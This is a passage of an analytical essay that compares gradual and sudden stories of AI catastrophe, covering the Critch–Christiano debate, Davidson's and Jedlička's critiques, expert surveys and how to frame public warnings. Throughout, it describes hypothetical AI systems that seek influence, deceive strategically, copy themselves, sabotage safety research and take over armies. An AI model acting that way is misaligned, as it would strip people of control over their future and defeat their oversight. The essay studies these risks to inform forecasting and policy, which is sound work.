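People also tend to compare a broad story with a detailed one. "Humans lose control through many small steps" covers a huge number of possible futures, while "Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and their successor kills almost everyone in mid-2030" covers very few. Suppose gradual and sudden catastrophes each have an 8% chance, and any one detailed plot has a 0.1% chance. Someone who compares gradual catastrophes in general with the plot of *AI 2027* will think the gradual story is eighty times likelier, although gradual and sudden catastrophes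 are equally likely. It would be just as unfair to compare sudden catastrophes in general with the version of the Production Web in which the oxygen runs out.

A fair comparison requires working out what would have to happen for each kind of story to come true. Sceptics have long asked this about sudden stories. Gradual stories have received less scrutiny, but a few critics have looked closely at the parts they leave vague.

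### Where would the resources go?

In 2021, in the comments on Critch's post about the Production Web, Christiano asked what would happen if every company's AI system really did work for its shareholders. Such a company would still automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. But the shareholders would own the proceeds, and Christiano asked when the company would start using those proceeds against their interests. If food and oxygen were running short, the AI system would try very hard to secure both because its shareholders need them to survive, and it could have explained the problem to the board long before then.

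Critch replied with a story about a company's board. At first the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach a deal.

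Christiano saw this as a plain case of misaligned AI, since a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting ever further from what they want is exactly what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays 1. This is a good warning about errors that build up uncorrected, which is why it matters so much that the boards cancelled their meetings.

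They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Christiano thought it cost very little. He imagined an investor who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%, and asked what happens by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the investor's wealth grows by a factor of

10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900,

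so their share of the world falls by about 31%. Christiano's own rough figure was a half. Either way, the investor ends up thousands of times richer and has lost only part of their share.

This pressure is much weaker than the pressure to automate. In the hypothetical market described earlier, firms with human staff quickly fell behind because people are slow and expensive. Once every firm has automated, a ruthless firm's main remaining advantage is that it pays its owners less.

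Critch agreed that supporting humans would be only a small burden in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could be a real advantage early on. He described two cultures that want to preserve those values. One develops a business subculture that cares only about growth, which makes it more productive, and the other then tolerates a similar subculture to keep up. Christiano asked for an example of how such businesses would work together against the countries they came from. An American manufacturer, for instance, would lose money by giving its know-how to Chinese rivals. Critch suggested that highly automated companies might agree to charge one another less, but didn't work through the example.

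Another commenter pointed out that the United States, its allies and China make up much of the world economy and even more of the AI industry. The commenter also noted that such governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest about what was coming, these governments would have every reason to stop it and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

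Christiano has the stronger argument about extinction. Critch's story can still happen, but it happens because each board lets its AI system become less aligned. That makes competition one of the reasons to expect misaligned AI, and there is much less reason to treat the Production Web as a separate danger.

### Who has lost power?

Davidson put a similar challenge to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He could imagine all humans losing power even though researchers had solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guessed that this was ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, or a very small group of people holding nearly all the power.

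He argued that when AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income goes to the people who own the machines. If AI systems earned wages of their own, they would probably have little left to save, because it is easy to make more of them and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. People with money would also decide which films and news got made, because they would be paying for them. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and he saw little reason for them to compete so fiercely that they lost everything when truthful, superintelligent advisers were warning them. At worst, Davidson suggested, they could stay in a bunker while their AI systems fought, and take what the systems had won afterwards.

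Kulveit and his co-authors replied that an institution's AI systems may serve the institution rather than the person at the top. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in what it collects or how the money is used. They also doubted that money controls culture, because culture shapes what rich people want. They thought Elon Musk's opinions, for example, owed something to anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money. Another reply was that a leader might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which the AI does as it likes.

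Another commenter made a good objection to the example of the king, pointing out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and Louis XVI was executed. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what could happen if they refused. The commenter thought this looked more like AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering.

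Davidson also tried to write the strongest version of the story he was criticising. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but mostly serve their own ends. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, and they avoid AI systems that tell them unwelcome truths. Countries can't make a deal because none of them will let another country's AI inspect its own AI. Nobody is about to die, so leaders have little selfish reason to stop. Davidson found this story more convincing than he expected, though changes this large still seemed unlikely to him.

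Even this version needs AI that is somewhat misaligned, and Davidson doubted that the misalignment would last. Millions of AI researchers, each thinking over a hundred times faster than a human, would have years to work on alignment and might well solve it. If they were sabotaging the work instead, the story would become one about AI systems that seek power.

Davidson's "ten times less likely" applies to a narrow set of futures. If he gave the alternatives a 20% chance, he would give this set 2%. The set excludes futures in which gradual change leaves only a few owners and officials with power, which Davidson found much more convincing. For most people, such a future would be very like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, since nobody would need their work or have to listen to them. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity still has power over its future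 when only a few people do. Someone who finds the gradual story plausible may well have been imagining this version.

### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička's main complaint about gradual stories is that nobody in them fights back. The kings who fought to keep their thrones are an example of such resistance, and he describes several social processes that could slow the drift or change its course.

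People act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether workers blame AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it. People who share a grievance can then organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička can imagine politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs to it. He adds that the people losing jobs this time are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

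He also expects countries to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's government can control how companies use AI, and the United States mostly leaves companies alone. Early choices can fix a path for a long time, as the British Parliament's 1846 decision on the width of railway tracks did. Family life could also push in either direction, because some people will grow attached to AI companions while others will resent machines that tell them what to do.

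Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes so fast that it transforms the world. A social singularity is a sudden break in society caused by people expecting the technological one. It could come first and could even prevent the technological one, in which case people's belief in a forecast of disaster would have helped make the forecast false.

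The earlier market can show what resistance might do. Automated firms began with 5% of that market, and the ratio of their share to everyone else's grew by a factor of 1.2 a year. Suppose that strikes, boycotts and new laws reduce this factor by 0.04 for every ten percentage points of the market that machines hold. The factor is then

1.2 − 0.4 × (automated share),

which falls to 1 when machines hold half the market, so automation stops there. But suppose the resistance stops growing once machines hold a quarter of the market. The factor then never falls below 1.1, and the machines eventually take over almost everything.

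Jedlička has a reason to expect the first result, because more people have a grievance, while Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect the second, because strikers have less leverage when their employer needs fewer of them. Neither has shown which effect is stronger. That may depend on timing, since people who organise while employers still need them could win laws that last after strikes stop being effective.

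His own examples are mixed. He grants that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. People's attachment to AI companions would contribute to the drift. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Some gradual stories also include resistance. In *What failure looks like*, voters and governments push back, though without success.

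The post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions currently serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is too optimistic, the rest of their argument needs re-examining, including any remedy that relies on institutions correcting themselves.

### How each story depends on the other

Resistance could save people, but it could also turn a gradual story into a sudden one. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano said that he expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person who keeps giving instructions and can never find out why nothing happens. He expected a drift because he didn't expect people to push back very hard. If they did try to switch the machines off, he thought manipulation or violent conflict could follow, and by then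 AI systems might be running most of the armies. Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it may also make the sudden story more likely.

Which story is likelier also depends on how fast AI progresses. *What failure looks like* describes a world where AI has spread through the economy, which takes time. If progress were fast enough, Christiano expected the same problems to arise inside one laboratory, and the result to be closer to the stereotype of a sudden takeover.

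Christiano told Filan that it would probably take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human workers obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might expect only about a month. Christiano doubted such a fast jump because he expected AI systems that had only just matched human researchers to speed up the work only modestly at first. The next doubling in what AI can do would still take about six months to a year.

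Even five years is short for a gradual story, since automated firms in the invented market took 16 years to reach half of all sales. If Christiano is right about the pace, slow institutional decline may not have time to finish unless businesses and governments adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it. A reader who judges the story by how believable its lobbyists are will miss this timing problem.

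A sudden catastrophe can also prevent a gradual one by happening first. Kulveit accepts that his scenario matters most if there is no rapid loss of control before it, and Mowshowitz says much the same in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early takeover, and a 30% chance of gradual loss of control if that doesn't happen. The overall chance of gradual loss is then 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Someone who accepts the same 30% but puts the chance of an early takeover at 60% will get 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. A low estimate for the gradual story may therefore come from someone who thinks the sudden one is likely.

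The changes described in the gradual story can also make the sudden one more likely. Kulveit argues that they raise the risk of coups, and one of his co-authors said he was interested in them largely because of their effect on the risk of takeover. A coup is easier if the army is automated and people can't halt the country by refusing to work. The damage would probably be worse too. In the discussion of Davidson's post, one commenter argued that even a seriously misaligned AI might not be catastrophic if people were still indispensable to the economy. Another replied that terrible governments have mostly not killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to the economy's dependence on them.

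A forecaster has to decide whether to count a takeover as a sudden or a gradual catastrophe if it ends quickly but succeeds only because of ten years of drift.

### What specialists have estimated

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. Respondents were told to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and gave the probability that it had happened by each of several different routes, or in some other way.

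| Scenario | What happens | Nearest kind of story |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Sudden |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Many AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically | Gradual build-up, sudden end |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some influence | Gradual |
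| War | AI makes a war between humans much worse | Neither |
| Misuse | People use AI to cause the catastrophe on purpose | Neither |

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. By this measure, specialists rated the gradual and sudden stories about equally likely.

The researchers disagreed, though. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and nearly everyone gave at least one scenario 10% or less. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The typical researcher rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had picked their answers at random. Similar medians can therefore occur despite strong disagreement, and we would also expect them from people who don't know and spread their guesses evenly.

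The survey's definitions put the gradual story at a disadvantage. Researchers were told to exclude from Part I any future in which "Superintelligence" or Part II also happened, so years of drift that ended in a takeover counted only as a takeover. The figure for Part I is therefore a minimum for how much gradual loss of control matters, and we can't tell from the survey how much higher the true figure is. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett acknowledge that their scenarios overlap and call the results "signposts".

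The survey also doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents had to assume one. They had chosen to work on these risks, and they answered more than six years ago, long before *Gradual Disempowerment* or the attack on Hugging Face. Of these respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field, but this may only mean that they had come to take other dangers more seriously.

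In his 2021 exchange with Christiano and others, Critch put at least a 10% chance on a race between cultures that erodes human control until everyone dies this century, and at most 3% on a takeover by a single AI system. Davidson thought the gradual story was much less likely than the sudden one. Both could be right, because Davidson's low estimate is only for worlds where alignment is solved, while Critch's race can involve AI systems that have become badly misaligned.

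Researchers can test parts of a story against evidence about AI systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that a power-seeking AI would need, such as deceiving people strategically or copying itself. They judged loss of control to such an AI "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it but the evidence has serious limitations. This rating is not an estimate of probability or a description of how believable the idea feels.

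Strategic deception had the broadest support. Only two studies tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, and their results conflicted. The biggest weakness was that the tests took place in artificial settings, so the systems might behave differently in the real world. The review covered systems available up to mid-2025, so it could not consider the Hugging Face attack, which targeted a real company.

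Uuk and colleagues left out what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because of competition or because they trust AI. This makes up most of the gradual story. Laboratories can test whether an AI system lies, but not whether a government will keep paying pensions to people it no longer needs. Uuk and colleagues warn regulators that risks with complicated causes can seem less well supported than simpler ones, even when they are just as dangerous. They were comparing loss of control with other AI risks, but the warning applies at least as well to gradual loss of control compared with sudden loss.

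## Which story should people who warn about AI tell?

Experts disagree about which kind of catastrophe is likelier, so people who warn about AI can't just repeat the story experts endorse. They also have to consider what each story will lead listeners to support. Someone who fears that companies will automate until nobody needs workers may want taxes on automation, while someone who fears a rogue AI swarm may want inspectors inside AI companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that shared pictures of the future influence which problems institutions work on, what they fund and how they regulate.

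### Is "gradual disempowerment" too comfortable a term?

In early 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted that people would misuse the term "gradual disempowerment" and said he intended to avoid it. He cited Christiano's writing as a precedent. Ngo thought much of it had usefully corrected Yudkowsky's way of thinking, but that it had also given people at AI companies an excuse to call their work AI safety even if it had no chance of working on much more powerful systems. He expected the new term to help people who are uncomfortable with the idea of takeover but want to count as part of the AI safety movement when it suits them.

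Kulveit saw some risk of this but said it mostly didn't match his experience. Gradual disempowerment is not a convenient idea for someone who wants to justify doing whatever helps their company. In his experience, a strange coalition would rather not think about it: people who want everyone to stay frightened of dying soon, people who want a company they trust to win the race, and people who would prefer a neat technical puzzle without politics.

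He also objected to avoiding the term "gradual disempowerment". Ngo groups his own related research under headings such as "understanding power", but that is a field of study, while gradual disempowerment is a process that might happen. People who stopped using the term would have to invent another name for the process or stop thinking about it.

Ngo replied that he didn't expect to see much misuse yet, because most people using the term were sincere and already worried about takeover. His prediction is therefore hard to check for now. But he also moved closer to Kulveit's position, saying he might use the term for the specific danger and avoid it only as a name for a group of people or ideas. Kulveit and his co-authors already do something similar. They call the wider field "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", where AGI means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, although the title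 of their paper would have made an easier brand.

Some commenters worried instead that campaigns about present harms would take over the term. The gradual story has to cover lost jobs and manipulative software, so people who care only about those could adopt the term and leave out the catastrophe. One commenter feared that political parties would then take sides, and that the side opposed to disempowerment would attach so many other causes to the issue that it would achieve nothing.

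People can use present harms as a reason to set takeover aside. Grossman (2026) writes in the subtitle of *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI's problems are "widespread and multiplying" but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings about takeover make people set aside present harms, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their result is about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A person can worry about both jobs and takeover, but a regulator who assigns staff to one has fewer people left to study the other.

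Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested "inexorable disempowerment" instead of "gradual disempowerment" because of what people associate with "gradual". The new word would make it harder to assume that there is plenty of time. But no one has shown that the process would be inexorable, and Davidson and Jedlička dispute whether people would be unable to stop it.

### How Vox retold Christiano's story

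Ngo's main example of a story becoming too comfortable was Dylan Matthews's 2019 article for the news site Vox, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." The article retold *What failure looks like* for a general audience and changed its second half in several places.

| | Christiano's post | Vox's version |
|---|---|---|
| What it means to seek influence | Expanding, as organisms and growth-obsessed companies do | Being good at persuading people, as a founder persuades investors |
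| Why the systems fail us | They come to gain more from a collapse than from cooperating | They get worse at their intended tasks |
| What remains afterwards | Powerful systems that people probably can't get rid of | Persuasive machines whose advice some people still follow |

A machine that gives bad advice is much less frightening than one that nobody can remove. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected in the comments under *What failure looks like* that Vox seemed to think the scenario never involved a robot army taking over. He largely blamed Christiano's wording, which he said systematically misled readers. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by that stage of the scenario, so AI systems in conflict with humans would have military force that humans couldn't overcome.

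Christiano agreed that Vox had misread "influence". He had meant it to include control of the military, but accepted that people don't think of that when they hear the word. He also admitted a miscommunication about how the story ends. He wrote that the second half "really is more like Terminator", and that a phrase like "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

Even an accurate summary of Part I would have misled people. Christiano told Shulman that he expected a robot takeover fairly soon after the slow decline, perhaps about a year later. He said the most misleading part was the last sentence of Part I, in which humans spread through the stars. He had focused on the slow period because it included people's last chances to change the outcome. Shulman thought this focus had kept Christiano from making the outcome clear.

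Ngo suspects that Christiano and Vox both played down the robot armies to distance themselves from Yudkowsky's scenarios. Christiano gave other reasons. He thought AI systems would probably win before they could defeat a united humanity in open war, so emphasising the war might suggest that unity would keep people safe. He also wanted a story that didn't need a fast takeoff or a war, so that readers could separate doubts about those from doubts about whether there was any risk. He didn't know whether Vox had misread the second half or had framed it to fit an angle it had already chosen. The story clearly became milder as it was passed on, but there is little evidence that anyone softened it to avoid discomfort.

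In a 2021 discussion about how suddenly AI would advance, Yudkowsky complained that people preferred Christiano's "nonconcrete cheerful writing", so he had to argue on their terms because they wouldn't engage on his. He was talking about forecasts based on past technologies, and he offered no evidence about readers. Cotra pointed out that Shulman had also criticised Christiano for being too abstract, although Shulman largely shared Christiano's side of the argument with Yudkowsky. A gradual story can therefore be concrete, as the Production Web is. Ngo went back to Christiano's post for examples of influence-seeking systems and found it all very vague. When a writer says only that humans "lose control", readers can imagine whatever version troubles them least.

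### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should work with people's discomfort rather than against it. They advise starting with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message test, because politicians rarely take on a powerful industry over an issue that few voters rank highly. They compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one cause. Outrage about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, which might later help prevent a catastrophe.

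They acknowledge that this might not happen. A campaign could stall after winning age limits for chatbots, which might satisfy the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with larger dangers.

Even the stronger laws would help more in some stories than in others. Whistleblower protections would help in *AI 2027*, where a leak gives the public its best chance to intervene. A safety test before release would come too late to stop Sable, which escapes while its makers are still training it. None of the four measures would do much to stop companies from automating because their rivals have. Campaigners who start with jobs and children therefore need to know which catastrophe they hope to prevent, and check that the law they are asking for would help prevent it.

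The people giving this advice came to the subject in a different way, which is slightly awkward. Trippenbach and colleagues say that members of the AI safety community were "all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but think such people are unusual. They may well be right, and a campaign for a law needs millions of ordinary supporters. But a research field needs only a few thousand people, and warnings of extinction could still be a good way to find them.

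They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy although it was about an existential threat. They think it did so because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more effective as AI does more visible damage. They ran their message test nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it may already understate how well a message about rogue AI would do.

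Steckler gives similar advice about a different audience. He expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss dramatic takeover plots, and thinks warnings about poorly controlled AI in military systems would persuade them more easily. He considers it fortunate that both dangers have many of the same remedies. Some remedies do address both, such as keeping unreliable AI systems away from weapons. But an official who has prepared only for malfunctioning drones may not think to ask whether an AI company's own agents are sabotaging its safety research.

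### One story for both jobs

People who warn about AI might avoid the choice by telling a story that begins gradually and ends suddenly. "Catastrophe through Chaos", published in January 2025 by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, is one such story. Christiano's two halves also fit together this way. Even *Terminator 2* begins gradually. In the passage that *The case for Terminator analogies* quotes, the company behind Skynet first becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and its uncrewed stealth bombers fly with a perfect record.

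A gradual beginning makes the ending easier to believe, because it explains how the AI got its power. Steckler's objection that an AI system couldn't operate most of today's military equipment is much weaker against a story in which armies have spent ten years replacing that equipment.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments and armies come to depend heavily on AI. If they do, the chance of a takeover is 10%, and if they don't, it is 1%. The overall chance is

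0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 6.4%.

A reader who had been picturing today's army might have put the danger at 1%, and would have good reason to raise that estimate after hearing the combined story. But the combined story has only a 6% chance of happening, even though its opening has a 60% chance. A reader who finds the opening convincing and stays equally confident to the end will overestimate the danger by a factor of ten.

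Anyone telling a combined story also has to defend some steps that neither half needs alone. Jedlička observes that gradual accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. That assumption is harder to defend when the story also includes widespread chaos, because riots or a trade war could close the chip factories before any AI system was ready to take over.

The slow part also has to last long enough to matter. Shulman doubted that it would, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the ability to do that, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine a mixed result in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's stay under human control, but he thought the extremes were more likely.

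Then the AI systems have to turn on humans at about the same time. Ngo questioned this in the comments on Christiano's post, arguing that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse and so would have reason to police one another. He compared the danger to every world leader launching a coup at once, which might be impossible to recover from but isn't very likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that it could happen without much coordination, as in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power at around the same time. AI systems might likewise each act on their own, especially if they expected humans to take back power later. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

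Nobody has tested whether readers take in both the gradual and sudden halves of a combined story. Engagious' script covered both present problems and catastrophe, but no plot connected them. Vox's article is discouraging because it conveyed the sudden half of Christiano's post badly, even though the post had both.

### Telling a story you believe

People may choose a story because it moves listeners or because they think it will probably happen. Steckler thinks a military takeover is unlikely, so he can in good conscience recommend talking about imminent risks. If Cotra followed his advice and stopped mentioning takeover, she might give the same speech as Steckler, but she would be leaving out a danger she takes seriously.

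We can't conclude from a mild story that its author is hiding something. Christiano thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he suggested this was why he and Shulman pictured failure differently. For an optimist, the most realistic failures are those where people nearly succeed, while a pessimist expects to fail completely.

To put numbers on this, suppose we score how well alignment turns out, and call any score below 0 a catastrophe. An optimist expects scores to follow a bell curve centred on 2, and a pessimist expects one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the centre is μ, the average score among the catastrophes is

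μ − φ(μ) ÷ Φ(−μ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. This gives about −0.4 for the optimist and −1.3 for the pessimist. Both could honestly describe what they think a typical catastrophe would look like, and the pessimist's story would be much grimmer.

It is harder to be honest when the most persuasive story isn't the one the speaker thinks most likely. Suppose Eva, a campaigner who thinks a sudden takeover is five times as likely as a gradual loss of control, is invited to talk to a parents' association about chatbots. She can talk only about chatbots without deceiving anyone, as long as she believes what she says, because nobody expects one talk to cover every danger. If a parent asks what worries her most, she has to say a takeover. If she asks the parents to sign a petition for a law, she should tell them before they sign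 that she supports it mainly because it might prevent a takeover. She also shouldn't reassure them that the danger is nothing like *Terminator* if she expects machines to end up controlling the armies.

This may lose her some signatures. But parents who find out later that she was mainly worried about something else may stop trusting her about chatbots too, and opponents could use that to argue against the law. If parents never find out, they may be satisfied with an age limit and stop campaigning, even though it does nothing about the danger she cares about most.

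Writers should also tell readers which parts they made up. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, does this well in a post on his blog, Cold Takes. Before telling a story about misaligned AI, he says that it describes what might happen if people pay little attention to the problem. He adds that he made it concrete on purpose, so the details are very unlikely to match the future, and he marks where the hypothetical part ends. Yudkowsky and Soares were similarly open about Sable's pace, but only outside the story, where many readers won't see the explanation.

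In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai worried that a vivid story about one danger would stick in readers' minds and make them think it was the main or only one, unless the writer strongly emphasized that there were others. Another commenter wondered whether it would be best to stop telling stories of doom altogether. That would avoid the problem, but writers would lose a useful way to test abstract arguments.

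In September 2026, several people at AI companies said plainly what they feared. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen remained more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another, but Hubinger had given both an outcome and a probability, so readers knew exactly what he was asking them to believe.
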